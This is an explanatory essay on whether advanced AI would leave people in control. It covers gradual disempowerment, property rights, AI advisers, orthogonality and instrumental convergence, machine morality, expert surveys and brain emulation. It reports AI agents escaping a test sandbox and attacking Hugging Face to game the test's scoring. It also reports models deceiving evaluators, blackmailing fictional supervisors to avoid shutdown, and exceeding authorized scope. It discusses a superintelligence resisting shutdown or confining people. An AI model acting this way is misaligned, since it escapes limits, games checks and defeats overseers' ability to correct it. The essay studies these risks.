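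AI also differs from oil in that its owners can move it to another country. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, explains how high returns would speed up such a move. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its taxes, so she puts all her new investment in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, it takes about a decade before she has twice as much in the low-tax country. If it earns 100%, it takes a year at most. An oil state can tax its wells without losing them to another country, but a state that depended on AI would have to keep investors happy, and it might listen to them much more than to voters.

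Trammell and Patel nevertheless think people could keep democratic control after their labour had become useless. Political power may come not only from being needed for production but also from being able to destroy things. AI could spread that ability widely, for example by helping people to engineer viruses. They think that with some imagination, people could design a system that shares power on purpose, much as they took up exercise once work no longer kept them fit. Usefulness isn't the only possible source of power, but relying on the threat of viruses is alarming, because a population that can threaten its government with them can also kill itself by accident. The threat might not work anyway against a superintelligence that could cure any disease.

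### Growing richer while losing influence

People can lose influence even if their wealth grows every year. Suppose humans own 90% of all wealth and it grows by 5% a year. AI-run holdings, meaning companies and funds whose AI managers no person can direct or replace, own the other 10% and grow by 10% a year. With continuous growth, after *t* years

human share = 90e^(0.05*t*) / (90e^(0.05*t*) + 10e^(0.10*t*)) = 9 / (9 + e^(0.05*t*)).

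If total wealth starts at 100 units, this gives:

| Years | Human wealth | AI-run wealth | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| 20 | 245 | 74 | 77% |
| 40 | 665 | 546 | 55% |
| 60 | 1,808 | 4,034 | 31% |
| 100 | 13,357 | 220,265 | 6% |

Nobody steals from people, and they never become poorer from one year to the next. After 60 years, their wealth is about 20 times larger. But their share of total wealth falls below half after 44 years and to about 31% after 60.

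Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can't get what they need. Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment if people and AI systems wanted the same scarce things. In the example, total wealth grows about 58-fold in 60 years. If the price of land rose as fast, people who were 20 times richer could afford only about a third as much land as before. They could still buy much more of everything that had become cheap, such as medicine or entertainment.

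The result depends heavily on how much faster AI-run holdings grow than human wealth. If the gap were only one percentage point, people would still own 83% after 60 years. But the gap can be large even if AI systems are no better at investing. If everyone earns 10% a year, and AI systems reinvest all of it while people spend half, AI-run holdings grow 10% a year and human wealth grows 5%, as in the example. Trammell and Patel argue similarly that, among humans, once nearly all income comes from capital, those who persistently save the most end up owning nearly everything.

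A tax could stop the decline. If governments took 5% of the AI-run holdings each year, those holdings would grow no faster than human wealth. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a related case in which a foreign owner, rather than AI systems, reinvests untaxed profits from a country's automated economy, and the owner's share of the country's capital rises towards 70%. In the most extreme version, a package of measures that includes a public investment fund holds the foreign share below 60%. Both remedies have the same weakness, because whoever owns most of the economy has the means and the motive to oppose them.

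The most doubtful assumption is that AI-run wealth is beyond human control. If people own the shares and can dismiss the managers, both columns of the table are human wealth. On LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, one commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that shareholders today understand little of what their companies do and still get most of the profit. The commenter asks what would make shareholders lose their purchasing power.

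*How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper, describes one way people might lose control without anyone deciding it. A human who owns a company run by AI might rationally pay a successful AI by letting it use some of the company's assets for its own goals. People might also lose control through trusts. They already set up family trusts to stop their descendants from spending the money quickly, and an AI could manage one for centuries after the founder's death. Formal ownership wouldn't help much in either case. British officials collect taxes in the king's name, for example, but he doesn't decide how to spend them. The monarchy lost that power through rebellions and an execution, however, so this isn't an example of losing power without noticing.

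The example also treats a share of wealth as a share of power. A group with 31% of a company's shares can control it if the other owners are scattered and disagree. Whether 31% would be enough for humanity to keep control would depend on how well people cooperated compared with the AI systems.

### Whether human owners would keep their property

If people could live off investments, they might not have to be useful to anyone else. Trammell and Patel expect this to work very well for a few people. Capital's share of income in rich countries has historically stayed between 20 and 40%, because extra equipment is of little use without more workers to operate it. Once robots can do that work, they expect capital's share to approach 100%.

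Most people own too little for that to help them. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States, it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everybody owned the same mix of assets, full automation would raise the income figure to about 0.75. But poorer Americans mostly own houses, which contribute nothing to an automated economy, and 42% of Americans owned no stocks in 2022. Poorer Americans could keep every legal right to their property and still gain little from automation.

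These forecasts are about some humans getting ahead of others. Zvi objects in *Dos Capital* that they rest on unstated assumptions, including that humans will remain the main owners of capital, invest sensibly even though AI systems outmatch them, and have their property claims respected indefinitely. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho is also gloomier, and thinks the closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. He regards competition policy as a critical tool for spreading the benefits of AI.

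Governments could pay everyone a basic income, but it would have to keep up with the economy. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) finds that governments would have to tie the payment to total capital income, and notes that the owners of capital would have an incentive to lobby for the payment to grow more slowly. Suppose a basic income starts at 20% of capital income and grows by 5% a year while capital income grows by 10%. After 60 years, it is about 20 times as large but makes up only about 1% of capital income.

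The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should worry less about what AI systems want and more about whether they obey the law. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he compares a future among vastly superior robots to choosing a country to retire in. A retiree needs the locals to respect her property, but they don't have to be weak or share her values. She is safest if they use the same law to settle disputes among themselves, because then they have their own reasons to maintain it. In a very rich economy, a modest share of the wealth could buy humans a comfortable life.

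Guive Assadi develops this argument in *The case for AI property rights*. He puts Alaska's total wealth, excluding federal property, at about $1 trillion and asks why the other 49 states don't take it. They could amend the constitution and would easily win a war. His main answer is that after such a theft nobody would trust their own property rights, and the economy would collapse, as Russia's did when the Bolsheviks nationalized industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. AI systems that owned property would have the same reason to leave human property alone, even if humans did no useful work.

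Some arithmetic shows how strong this deterrent would be. Let *s* be the human share of all wealth, and suppose that seizing it would cause a panic that destroyed a fraction *c* of the AI systems' own holdings. Seizure pays only if

*s* > *c*(1 − *s*).

With a human share of 31%, the panic would have to destroy about 45% of the AI systems' wealth to deter them, but with a share of 6%, a loss of about 6% would be enough. So as the human share falls in the example, people would have less influence, but AI systems would also have less to gain by robbing them.

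This protection disappears if a theft from humans wouldn't frighten anyone else. Assadi accepts that a single superintelligence would have no other owners to worry about, and that AI systems with superhuman coordination might agree to rob only humans, but he thinks both are unlikely. He puts the chance of a sudden explosion in AI software at 5 to 10%, and expects AI systems to join the economy gradually, alongside people and under existing law. He also argues that big differences in sophistication needn't lead to theft, since Amazon doesn't seize the property of a man selling ice cream on a beach.

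But Amazon and the ice-cream seller answer to a government that is stronger than either. History is less reassuring where there was no such government. Assadi argues that even conquerors rarely took everything, but he accepts that the colonization of Tasmania was probably an exception. He also accepts that the United States broke its treaties with the Cherokees and took their land. He concludes that seizure is more likely when a powerful society suddenly meets a weak one. By that reasoning, human property would be most at risk in a fast singularity.

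*Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a post on Hanson's argument, asks what stops majorities from robbing minorities today. If the reasons would apply to any group of agents, people are probably safe. If they come from human feelings such as empathy, AI systems might not have them. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein use game theory to argue that under present law, humans and AI systems would each do best to disempower or destroy the other first. They argue that letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages would make peaceful trade worthwhile for both, even if AI systems lacked empathy. According to Assadi, however, they assume that AI systems will want to buy human labour, so their argument would fail once people had nothing left to sell.

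### Whether AI advisers would warn people

People heading for such a future would presumably have very capable AI systems to ask about it. In the LessWrong discussion, one critic argues that this would prevent the worst outcome, provided that each AI reliably does what its own user wants. People would ask what would happen under various forms of government and reject any form under which the AI predicted they would lose all their power. The critic doesn't expect this to require much cooperation, because shareholders and politicians would want to act on the warning to keep their own power. People who couldn't be bothered to ask could let an AI manage their affairs and compete on their behalf.

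One co-author replies that this is a good objection, and that the answer depends on how hard it is to coordinate. If it is easy, people might be fine. If it is hard, they could lose control even though they see it coming. Another commenter says coordination might be hard because, when AI systems can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organization that gives its human leaders hours or weeks to reach an informed decision won't survive.

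Suppose an AI advises the head of a shipping company to keep human approval for large contracts, because otherwise nobody at the company will understand its business in ten years. Her rivals sign contracts within seconds, while her staff take three days. If she follows the advice, she loses her customers, and the board replaces her with someone who ignores it. The advice is correct, but she can keep following it only if her rivals slow down too.

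The AI advisers could help the companies negotiate an agreement. But suppose it lasts only if all 20 large companies keep to it, and each has a 95% chance of doing so. If their choices are independent, the chance that it lasts is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. AI systems might also be very good at catching cheats. If better monitoring raised each company's chance to 99.5%, the agreement would have about a 90% chance of lasting. Trammell and Patel mention the same hope about a global tax on capital, and call it tenuous.

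Some people might not want the warning. One commenter proposes a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", by which an AI that satisfies the wishes of unwise people won't make them any wiser. A man who mostly wants to avoid upsetting thoughts may get an assistant that does what he wants and helps him avoid them. An assistant that made him face the facts instead would be steering him.

An AI's advice also depends on who developed it. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and governments to develop most systems and train them to serve those institutions. If a citizen asked such a system how to reform the government, it might politely refuse and offer help with managing stress instead.

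The critic accepts that people may waste resources or grab power from one another, but doesn't see how that would transfer power from humans to AI systems. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly concludes that the convincing versions of the story either involve AI systems with the wrong aims or end with a few humans in control. *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a follow-up to the original paper, says that people commonly avoid facing the problem by assuming future AI systems will solve it.

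The critic's argument is more convincing when applied to the most powerful people. A billionaire whose AI warns him early can move his money and fire his managers, but a clerk who has just lost her job may get the same warning and be unable to do anything about it. So AI advisers make it less likely that all humans would lose control, but they protect most people much less. One commenter's personal guess is that there is about a 40% chance of either something like gradual disempowerment or an extreme concentration of power with the loss of democracy, with no separate estimate for each.

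### What data on delegation can show

The economy as a whole still depends on human labour. If capital gets 20 to 40% of income, workers still get most of it, so AI hasn't removed the dependence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A sharp fall in labour's share would be a warning sign, but it wouldn't show whether AI systems or human owners had gained the influence that workers lost. Kulveit and colleagues therefore propose tracking AI's share of the economy separately from labour's and capital's.

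*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines real conversations with AI assistants for "situational disempowerment", in which relying on an AI leads people away from their own values or from an accurate view of the world. People can defer to an AI without being disempowered in this sense. Someone who lets an AI plan her meals loses nothing important, but she may lose a great deal if she lets it decide whether to leave her husband.

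Even a careful study of conversations can't show whether people are losing control of whole institutions. *Who's in Charge?* suggests a possible link between the two. Before AI systems compete with people on their own, teams of people and AI assistants will probably compete with people working without AI. If the teams' work reflects human values less well but is cheaper or better, it could win anyway, and a growing part of the economy would drift away from what people want while humans were still doing some of the work. Testing this prediction would require comparing what the teams produce with what people would have produced without AI.

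Figures on how much work people delegate to AI have a similar limit, because they don't show whether people could still do the work themselves. If AI systems led most of a laboratory's research, the researchers might find them convenient, or they might no longer be able to manage without them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that what matters is whether people could reverse the delegation in practice. For example, two hospitals might each use AI for 80% of their diagnoses, but one that has kept its specialists' skills current and rehearses working without the system could switch it off more easily than one that dismissed its specialists years ago.

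## Whether a superintelligence would serve human interests

If people gave up control, on purpose or by accident, their welfare would depend on the superintelligence's aims. Bostrom's solved world and Alexander's handovers both assume that these aims would suit people. Sceptics think a machine could be brilliant at pursuing goals that have nothing to do with people, while some optimists hope that any mind that clever would also be good.

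### Why a brilliant machine could have almost any goal

The disagreement is much older than computers. The philosopher David Hume held that reason can tell people how to get what they want but not what to want. If he was right, engineers could make a machine far cleverer without making it any kinder. Immanuel Kant held that some aims are irrational in themselves, and that a fully rational being would act morally. On his view, cleverer machines might also be morally better, as long as cleverness includes the kind of rationality Kant meant.

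In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends what he calls the *orthogonality thesis*, a claim close to Hume's. According to this thesis, with some caveats, nearly any level of intelligence is compatible with nearly any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. A superintelligence could devote itself to ending disease or to calculating as many digits of π as possible.

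The thesis is only about which minds are possible. It could be true even if every superintelligence people built turned out to be kind, so it doesn't show that a bad outcome is likely. But it does mean people can't assume a machine has good aims just because it is intelligent.

The danger comes from combining it with a second thesis, *instrumental convergence*. Under this thesis, agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and staying in operation. If a machine's only goal is to calculate digits of π, and people have a 10% chance of switching it off in any given year, it can expect to run for about ten years. If it could reduce that chance to 1%, it could expect to run for about a hundred years and calculate ten times as many digits. A machine with the goal of curing diseases would have the same reason to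 avoid being switched off, and both could use more computers.

Some goals are exceptions. A machine whose goal was to finish one small task and then stop would have little use for more resources, and one whose main goal was to let people correct it would have a reason not to resist. A machine with a reason to gain resources also may not have a good enough reason to steal them. Hanson and Assadi expect AI systems to buy what they need, at least while they must take other property owners into account.

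A critic might object that this argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. People seem to include the ability to question one's own aims when they predict that machines will surpass humans at everything, but they seem to mean skill at achieving whatever aims a machine has when they say that a superintelligence might care only about π. A machine that could question its aims might notice that π is not worth devoting its existence to.

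The best reply is that the second kind of intelligence is dangerous enough by itself. A machine could design computers, make plans and persuade people without evaluating whether its goal was worthwhile. If it did evaluate the goal, it would need a standard, and if that standard were how many digits of π it produced, it would conclude that devoting its existence to π was worthwhile.

### Whether greater intelligence would bring better morals

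The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?* (2024), explains why somemight expect a superintelligence to serve human interests. Cleverer people are usually better at reasoning and learning, which should include reasoning and learning about right and wrong. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, with exceptions such as Werner Heisenberg.

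The scientists who opposed the Nazis are weak evidence that a superintelligent machine would behave well. Even among people, brilliance doesn't guarantee decency. The physicists Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark both won Nobel Prizes and were enthusiastic Nazis. The scientists who opposed the Nazis also had human emotions, and most had grown up in families and societies that taught them to care about others. Even if intelligence helps people with those advantages behave well, it might not help a machine without them.

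Rafizadeh, a political scientist, makes a more popular version of the case in an Arab News column. He finds that the most intelligent people he meets tend to be among the kindest, and suggests that a far greater intelligence might discover that cruelty and domination are self-defeating. But he says he isn't using the usual definition of intelligence, and his seems to include the ability to see other people's perspectives. If a mind has to be kind to count as highly intelligent, the claim is true by definition and gives no reason to expect kindness from a machine that is brilliant only at science and strategy.

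Domination is also most likely to backfire among rough equals, who can retaliate or refuse to trade. Humans have dominated chickens, which can do neither, for thousands of years without suffering much for it.

An amoral superintelligence could still know a great deal about morality, just as a fraudster can understand honesty. It would probably need that knowledge, since it couldn't predict people's behaviour without understanding what they think is right. Some philosophers hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must be at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. Even if they're right, a superintelligence might only predict moral judgements without making any, or its motivation to do right might be much weaker than its other motives. Dung concludes that a superintelligence needn't be moral.

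People might also dislike living under a moral machine. In *Living with artificial intelligence*, the philosophers Huw Price and Karina Vold want machines to be ethically superhuman for safety's sake, but ask whether such machines would eventually have to police human values. Suppose a superintelligence correctly concluded that eating meat was a serious wrong and closed every farm that raised animals. It would be acting morally and benefiting far more animals than there are people, but many people would say it wasn't serving their interests. So even if Kant was right, an intelligence explosion might leave people under a moral ruler whose decisions they hated.

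In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, Van Belle (2026) asks what moral principles a conscious superintelligence might hold. He proposes eight and rates his confidence in each, but admits that the ratings are subjective and that he has no empirical evidence. He rates only two low, including the principle that beings that are more sentient have higher morals. He points out that power corrupts, and that a machine could become very powerful without becoming more conscious.

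He is highly confident in some other principles that would help people. A superintelligence might treat humans well because it hoped that an even smarter successor would treat it well. It might preserve humans in case they have experiences that it can't reproduce, or avoid harming them as a precaution. But he is equally confident that such systems would put their own needs above those of less sentient species, and that their morals would vary more than human morals do, so the worst might be more malicious than anyone can imagine.

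The successor argument relies on a bargain with a successor that doesn't exist yet and so can't agree to anything. Once in charge, the successor would have no obvious reason to reward its predecessor for treating humans well. People who worry about superintelligence are in a similar position now, since they have a reason to hope that stronger beings treat weaker ones well, but hardly any of them have stopped eating meat for that reason.

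The other helpful principles would protect people's lives and comfort but not their power. A superintelligence that valued human experience for its rarity would have good reason to keep humans safe and interesting, as the AI does in Tegmark's zookeeper scenario.

### How an indifferent superintelligence might treat people

A superintelligence that didn't hate people could still see them as an obstacle, because they use land and energy and might try to switch it off or build a rival. How it treated them would depend on how much it cared about them and how much trouble they could cause.

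Suppose, in arbitrary units, that providing for people costs it 1 and guarding them costs another 0.5. People left free would do *d* units of damage to its plans on average, while guarded people would do none. Getting rid of people costs nothing. If *w* is the value it places on people being alive and well, then

- value of leaving people free = *w* − 1 − *d*
- value of keeping them confined = *w* − 1.5
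- value of getting rid of them = 0.

| Its regard for people (*w*) | The threat they pose (*d*) | Free | Confined | Gone | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −11 | −1.5 | 0 | gets rid of them |
| 3 | 10 | −8 | 1.5 | 0 | confines them in comfort |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0 | leaves them free |

In the last two cases, the superintelligence cares about people equally, but it locks them up only while they are dangerous. Trammell and Patel hoped that ordinary people could keep their political power by being able to destroy things. A superintelligence might confine people because of that ability, unless they could use it before being stopped. People in the last case would be free because guarding them wasn't worth the trouble, so they would still be subordinate.

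The table also shows why some people are hopeful that a superintelligence would spare humans, who would need few of its resources. Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving people their share. If it valued their survival even a billionth as much as everything else it could do with the Sun's energy, sparing them would be worth it. Today's AI systems learn from human writing, and companies train them to be helpful, so it seems fairly likely that their successors would keep some regard for people.

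This argument has three weaknesses. First, leaving people the resources they use would be a small sacrifice only once the superintelligence can get resources from beyond Earth. While it is confined to Earth, people use a large part of the resources it can reach, and they would also be most able to stop it then. Second, a superintelligence with no regard for people would not make even a tiny sacrifice for them. Third, a superintelligence with a slight regard for people might value something slightly different from people as they are. If it cared a little about human happiness, for example, it might keep a thousand permanently cheerful humans and consider that enough.

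Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways intelligence might lead a machine to treat people well. It might find kindness useful, keep a benevolent disposition it already had, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judge each insufficient or unlikely unless people deliberately design for it. The first is the most fragile, because people would become less useful to the machine as it became more capable.

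### Hinton's proposal to build in maternal care

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has proposed one such design. As Rafizadeh describes it, Hinton thinks safety may require engineers to build something like maternal instincts into AI, so that it values people's well-being as a mother values her child's. A baby is far less capable than its mother but can still get her to feed it at night. Hinton accepts that people won't be able to overpower a superintelligence, so he looks for another reason it might take care of them.

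Van Belle gives his other low rating to the principle that a superintelligence would care for its family. He argues that care for offspring is a product of biological evolution, that care for parents developed in human societies where the old passed on knowledge, and that a machine needn't have either. He adds that humanity probably couldn't claim special treatment for having created it. His argument is a good reason not to expect maternal care to appear by itself, but Hinton wants people to build it deliberately.

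The harder question for Hinton is whether anyone could build a machine that cares for people as a mother does. Engineers would need to know what maternal care consists of, how to produce it in a machine, and how to tell it from a convincing imitation. Even after hundreds of millions of years of evolution, not every mother is loving. Machines might also become attached to other machines instead of people. Van Belle cites a 2026 study in which leading AI models seemed to put the preservation of other AI models above what people wanted.

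If a superintelligence cared for people as a mother does, they would be very well looked after, but they would also have the status of children. A mother decides when her child goes to bed and takes away the scissors, even if the child objects. Human children accept this more easily because they will grow up, and a good mother wants them to. Humans who stayed as they are would never catch up with a superintelligence, so they would remain dependent forever. Maternal care could therefore produce the benevolent kind of subordination, including treatment for the depressed man who refuses it. Hinton could reply that this is much better than dying.

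Engineers could aim for obedience instead. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that a superintelligence would be difficult to instruct sensibly, whether or not it wanted to follow the instructions. Suppose a mayor tells one to reduce traffic deaths. It thinks of ten thousand ways to do this that differ in their effects on how children spend their afternoons, which shops survive and whom people marry. The mayor has no views on most of these effects and no time to form any. The superintelligence will have to choose for her, and it can only choose well if it understands well what people want. So an obedient superintelligence would still need some of the judgement that Hinton hopes a caring one would have.

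### What the systems of 2026 have done

These arguments were almost entirely theoretical until recently. AI systems are now capable enough to provide some evidence, although none is a superintelligence.

In July 2026, AI agents escaped the isolated environment of an OpenAI hacking test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, says the OpenAI researchers running the test didn't know this was happening. OpenAI invited two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was scored and how to outwit it.

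This behavior looks a lot like instrumental convergence on a small scale. The agents were trying to do well on a test, and nobody had given them a goal of breaking into companies or gaining power. Hundreds of them still cooperated in exceeding their authority because it seemed useful. A far stronger system with an equally ordinary goal could do much more damage in the same way, and its developers might not find out until much later.

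But the agents were in a hacking test, so attacking a computer system was closer to their assigned work than it would have been for an agent booking flights. They were also trying to beat one test, and the investigators' findings don't suggest that they wanted to keep any power afterwards. The attack shows that training had failed to keep these agents within their limits, but not that they had a lasting goal that conflicted with human interests, let alone that a superintelligence would have one.

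More direct evidence about avoiding shutdown comes from situations that researchers constructed. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) mentions reports of models that tried to deceive evaluators, or to blackmail fictional supervisors who were about to shut them down. These situations show what models can do under pressure better than they show how often models would do it in ordinary use.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed to stay reliably within its authorized scope in internal tests. It is encouraging that the company found the problem and held the model back, but the case also shows that a newer model doesn't necessarily behave better. OpenAI could act only because the tests revealed the problem. A superintelligence might recognize the tests, which is one reason alignment is so hard to verify before a handover.

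The best news is that AI systems can work on safety themselves. In an August 2026 Anthropic study, automated researchers mitigated all ten of the AI model failures they targeted. If this approach keeps working, alignment research could speed up along with other technological progress. That would weaken the common worry that machines will improve too fast for human safety researchers to keep up.

Ten successes out of ten is a small sample. By the same arithmetic as for an AI ruler's record of good decisions, it gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate on similar problems is below about 26%. Mitigating a failure may also leave some of it in place. Somebody had already identified all ten failures, but the ones that would matter most in a superintelligence might be those that nobody has thought of or that the system is hiding.

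That success would also have to last through many generations of machines, since Good expected each to design the next. If each generation independently has a 95% chance of passing on good aims, the tenth has about a 60% chance of still having them. If each has a 99% chance, the tenth has about a 90% chance. The odds would be better if later generations could repair earlier mistakes, and worse if one bad generation could hide its aims from the people checking it.

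### What AI researchers expect

The largest surveys on this question come from AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

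In the most quoted question, researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. In the 2023 round, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). When all three versions of the question in the latest round are combined, 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%.

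The question covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so it partly covers subordination. Two researchers who both expected a benevolent dictator could give very different answers. One might answer 90% because they think losing control forever is as bad as extinction, while the other might answer 1% because they think people would be better off than ever. People often shorten the result to a 10% chance of everybody dying, as Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did when he told TVW that the median view is "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all".

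The 2023 round also asked researchers to assign probabilities totalling 100% to five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", of having machines that outperform people at every task. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* gives the previous round's examples as rapid growth in human flourishing for the best outcome and human extinction for the worst. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 68% of the researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Among these optimists, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, while 59% of the pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

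None of these figures is the probability that a superintelligence would be bad for people once it existed. The question about extinction and disempowerment also allows for the possibility that nobody ever builds one. If such a catastrophe could come only from a superintelligence, then

chance of catastrophe = chance that people build one × chance of catastrophe if they do.

A researcher who answers 10% and thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone will build a superintelligence must put the risk at 20% if someone does.

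The wording of a survey question can change forecasts by decades. In the latest round, the median researcher gave 2042 as the year by which there is an even chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. When asked instead when machines could take over every occupation, researchers gave 2098. The 56-year gap is strange because machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing effects like this one among the known weaknesses of expert surveys, along with selection effects.

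Survey results depend on who takes part, and people who care about a subject are more likely to do so. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. The AI Impacts sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Its answers are also from 2024, before the incidents and results of 2026.

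Newer surveys are much smaller. Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 48.5% expected AI to have a very or fairly good effect on humanity in the long run, 19.4% expected a somewhat negative effect, and 9.7% expected an extremely negative one. These percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities of each outcome. A Swedish newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts found no agreement. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors put the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 at 60 to 80%, some respondents thought it was low, and others said nobody knows enough to give a number.

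Hinton seems to belong partly to the last group. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was not unreasonable, but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Tegmark told CBS News that humans would probably lose control in the next few decades if the race to build superintelligent robots were completely unfettered. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the danger of an unstoppable AI takeover is overblown and worries more about a few companies or governments controlling AI.

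LeCun's worry suggests that experts who disagree about the danger may still agree on whether intelligence brings kindness. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. One expects whoever builds superintelligence first to keep control of it and dominate everyone else. Another expects humanity to lose control and then die out or be permanently disempowered. The third expects AI to replace a lot of human work without being powerful enough to overturn the existing order. None of these camps expects a superintelligence outside human control to be kind.

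## Whether people could live inside computers, and who would control them there

A superintelligence that cared about people might offer them a life inside its computers, where a palace would take up no land and need no builders. To accept, people would have to become *emulations* (also called uploads), which are human minds reproduced in a computer by copying the structure and workings of a brain. People would want to know whether the mind in the computer would really be theirs, and what the *host* could do to it. The host is whoever controls the computers that run an emulation or a virtual world.

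### How to copy a brain

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, say that emulation requires three things: recording how a brain works, mapping its structure, and running a model of it in a body. Mapping takes two steps, so the whole process goes roughly like this:

1. While the animal is alive, researchers record how its neurons respond to what it senses and does.
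2. After its death, they fix the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope.
3. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a *connectome*, a map of the neurons and of the synapses that connect them.
4. Modellers write rules for how each neuron and synapse behaves, run the model, and connect it to a robot or a virtual body.

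The rules can be very simple. One popular model treats a neuron as a leaky bucket. If *V* is its voltage, *V*₀ its resting level and *τ* a number that is larger the more slowly it leaks, then

*τ* × d*V*/d*t* = (*V*₀ − *V*) + input from other neurons.

The voltage drifts back to its resting level unless other neurons push it up. When it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sends a signal to the neurons it connects to, and resets.

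Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argue in *Whole Brain Emulation* that nobody would need to understand how the brain thinks to emulate one on a computer. A complete list of its parts, with rules for how each part changes from moment to moment, could be enough.

A program can also imitate a person without being an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on a woman's diary. It might write exactly as she does, but if her sister asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would have the memory or report that it had none. In most conversations the sister might find the two equally convincing, which would make it hard for a court to decide which of them was a person.

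### How much computing a mind would need

Nobody knew in 2008 how much detail an emulation needs, and nobody knows now. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore made separate estimates for different levels of detail, including these:

| What the model keeps track of | Memory, in terabytes | Operations per second | Affordable for $1 million, fast trend | Affordable for $1 million, slow trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
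| Which neurons fire, and their connections | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| The electrical state of each part of each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Proteins and other chemicals in each part | 10 million | 10²⁶ | 2048 | 2093 |
| Single molecules | 310 trillion | 10⁴³ | 2111 | 2201 |

The years refer to processing power. The fast trend is for supercomputers, and the slow trend is for ordinary computers. Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if emulating the brain's electrical state is enough.

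The fast trend predicted faster progress than occurred. In 2022, Frontier, an American supercomputer that cost about $600 million, became the first machine officially ranked above 10¹⁸ operations per second. The slow trend was closer, implying that a $1 billion project could reach that level in about 2023. But Sandberg and Bostrom also expected raw computing power to be one of the field's main constraints. Zanichelli and colleagues now think that memory and the links between chips are tighter constraints on simulating mammal brains, and that the most serious shortage is data about real brains.

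The virtual world would need far less computing than the people living in it. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a convincing environment for all the senses would take several hundred trillion operations per second. If it took 500 trillion, even the simplest model of a resident's brain would need 2,000 times as much computing as her surroundings. A host that wanted to save money would gain almost nothing by making those surroundings plainer, so it would run her more slowly or switch her off instead.

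### How far researchers have got

| Animal | What researchers have mapped | What the models can do |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm, 302 neurons | About ten complete nervous systems | Reproduce basic behaviours in a virtual body |
| Adult fruit fly, about 160,000 neurons | The brain and nerve cord of a female and of a male | Predict some of the circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | The whole brain in images, with the map still in progress | Predict part of how the fish controls its eyes |
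| Mouse, 70 million neurons | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | Imitate patches of cortex, with partly guessed wiring |
| Human, 86 billion neurons | A cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the brain | Test whether computers can handle a model that large |

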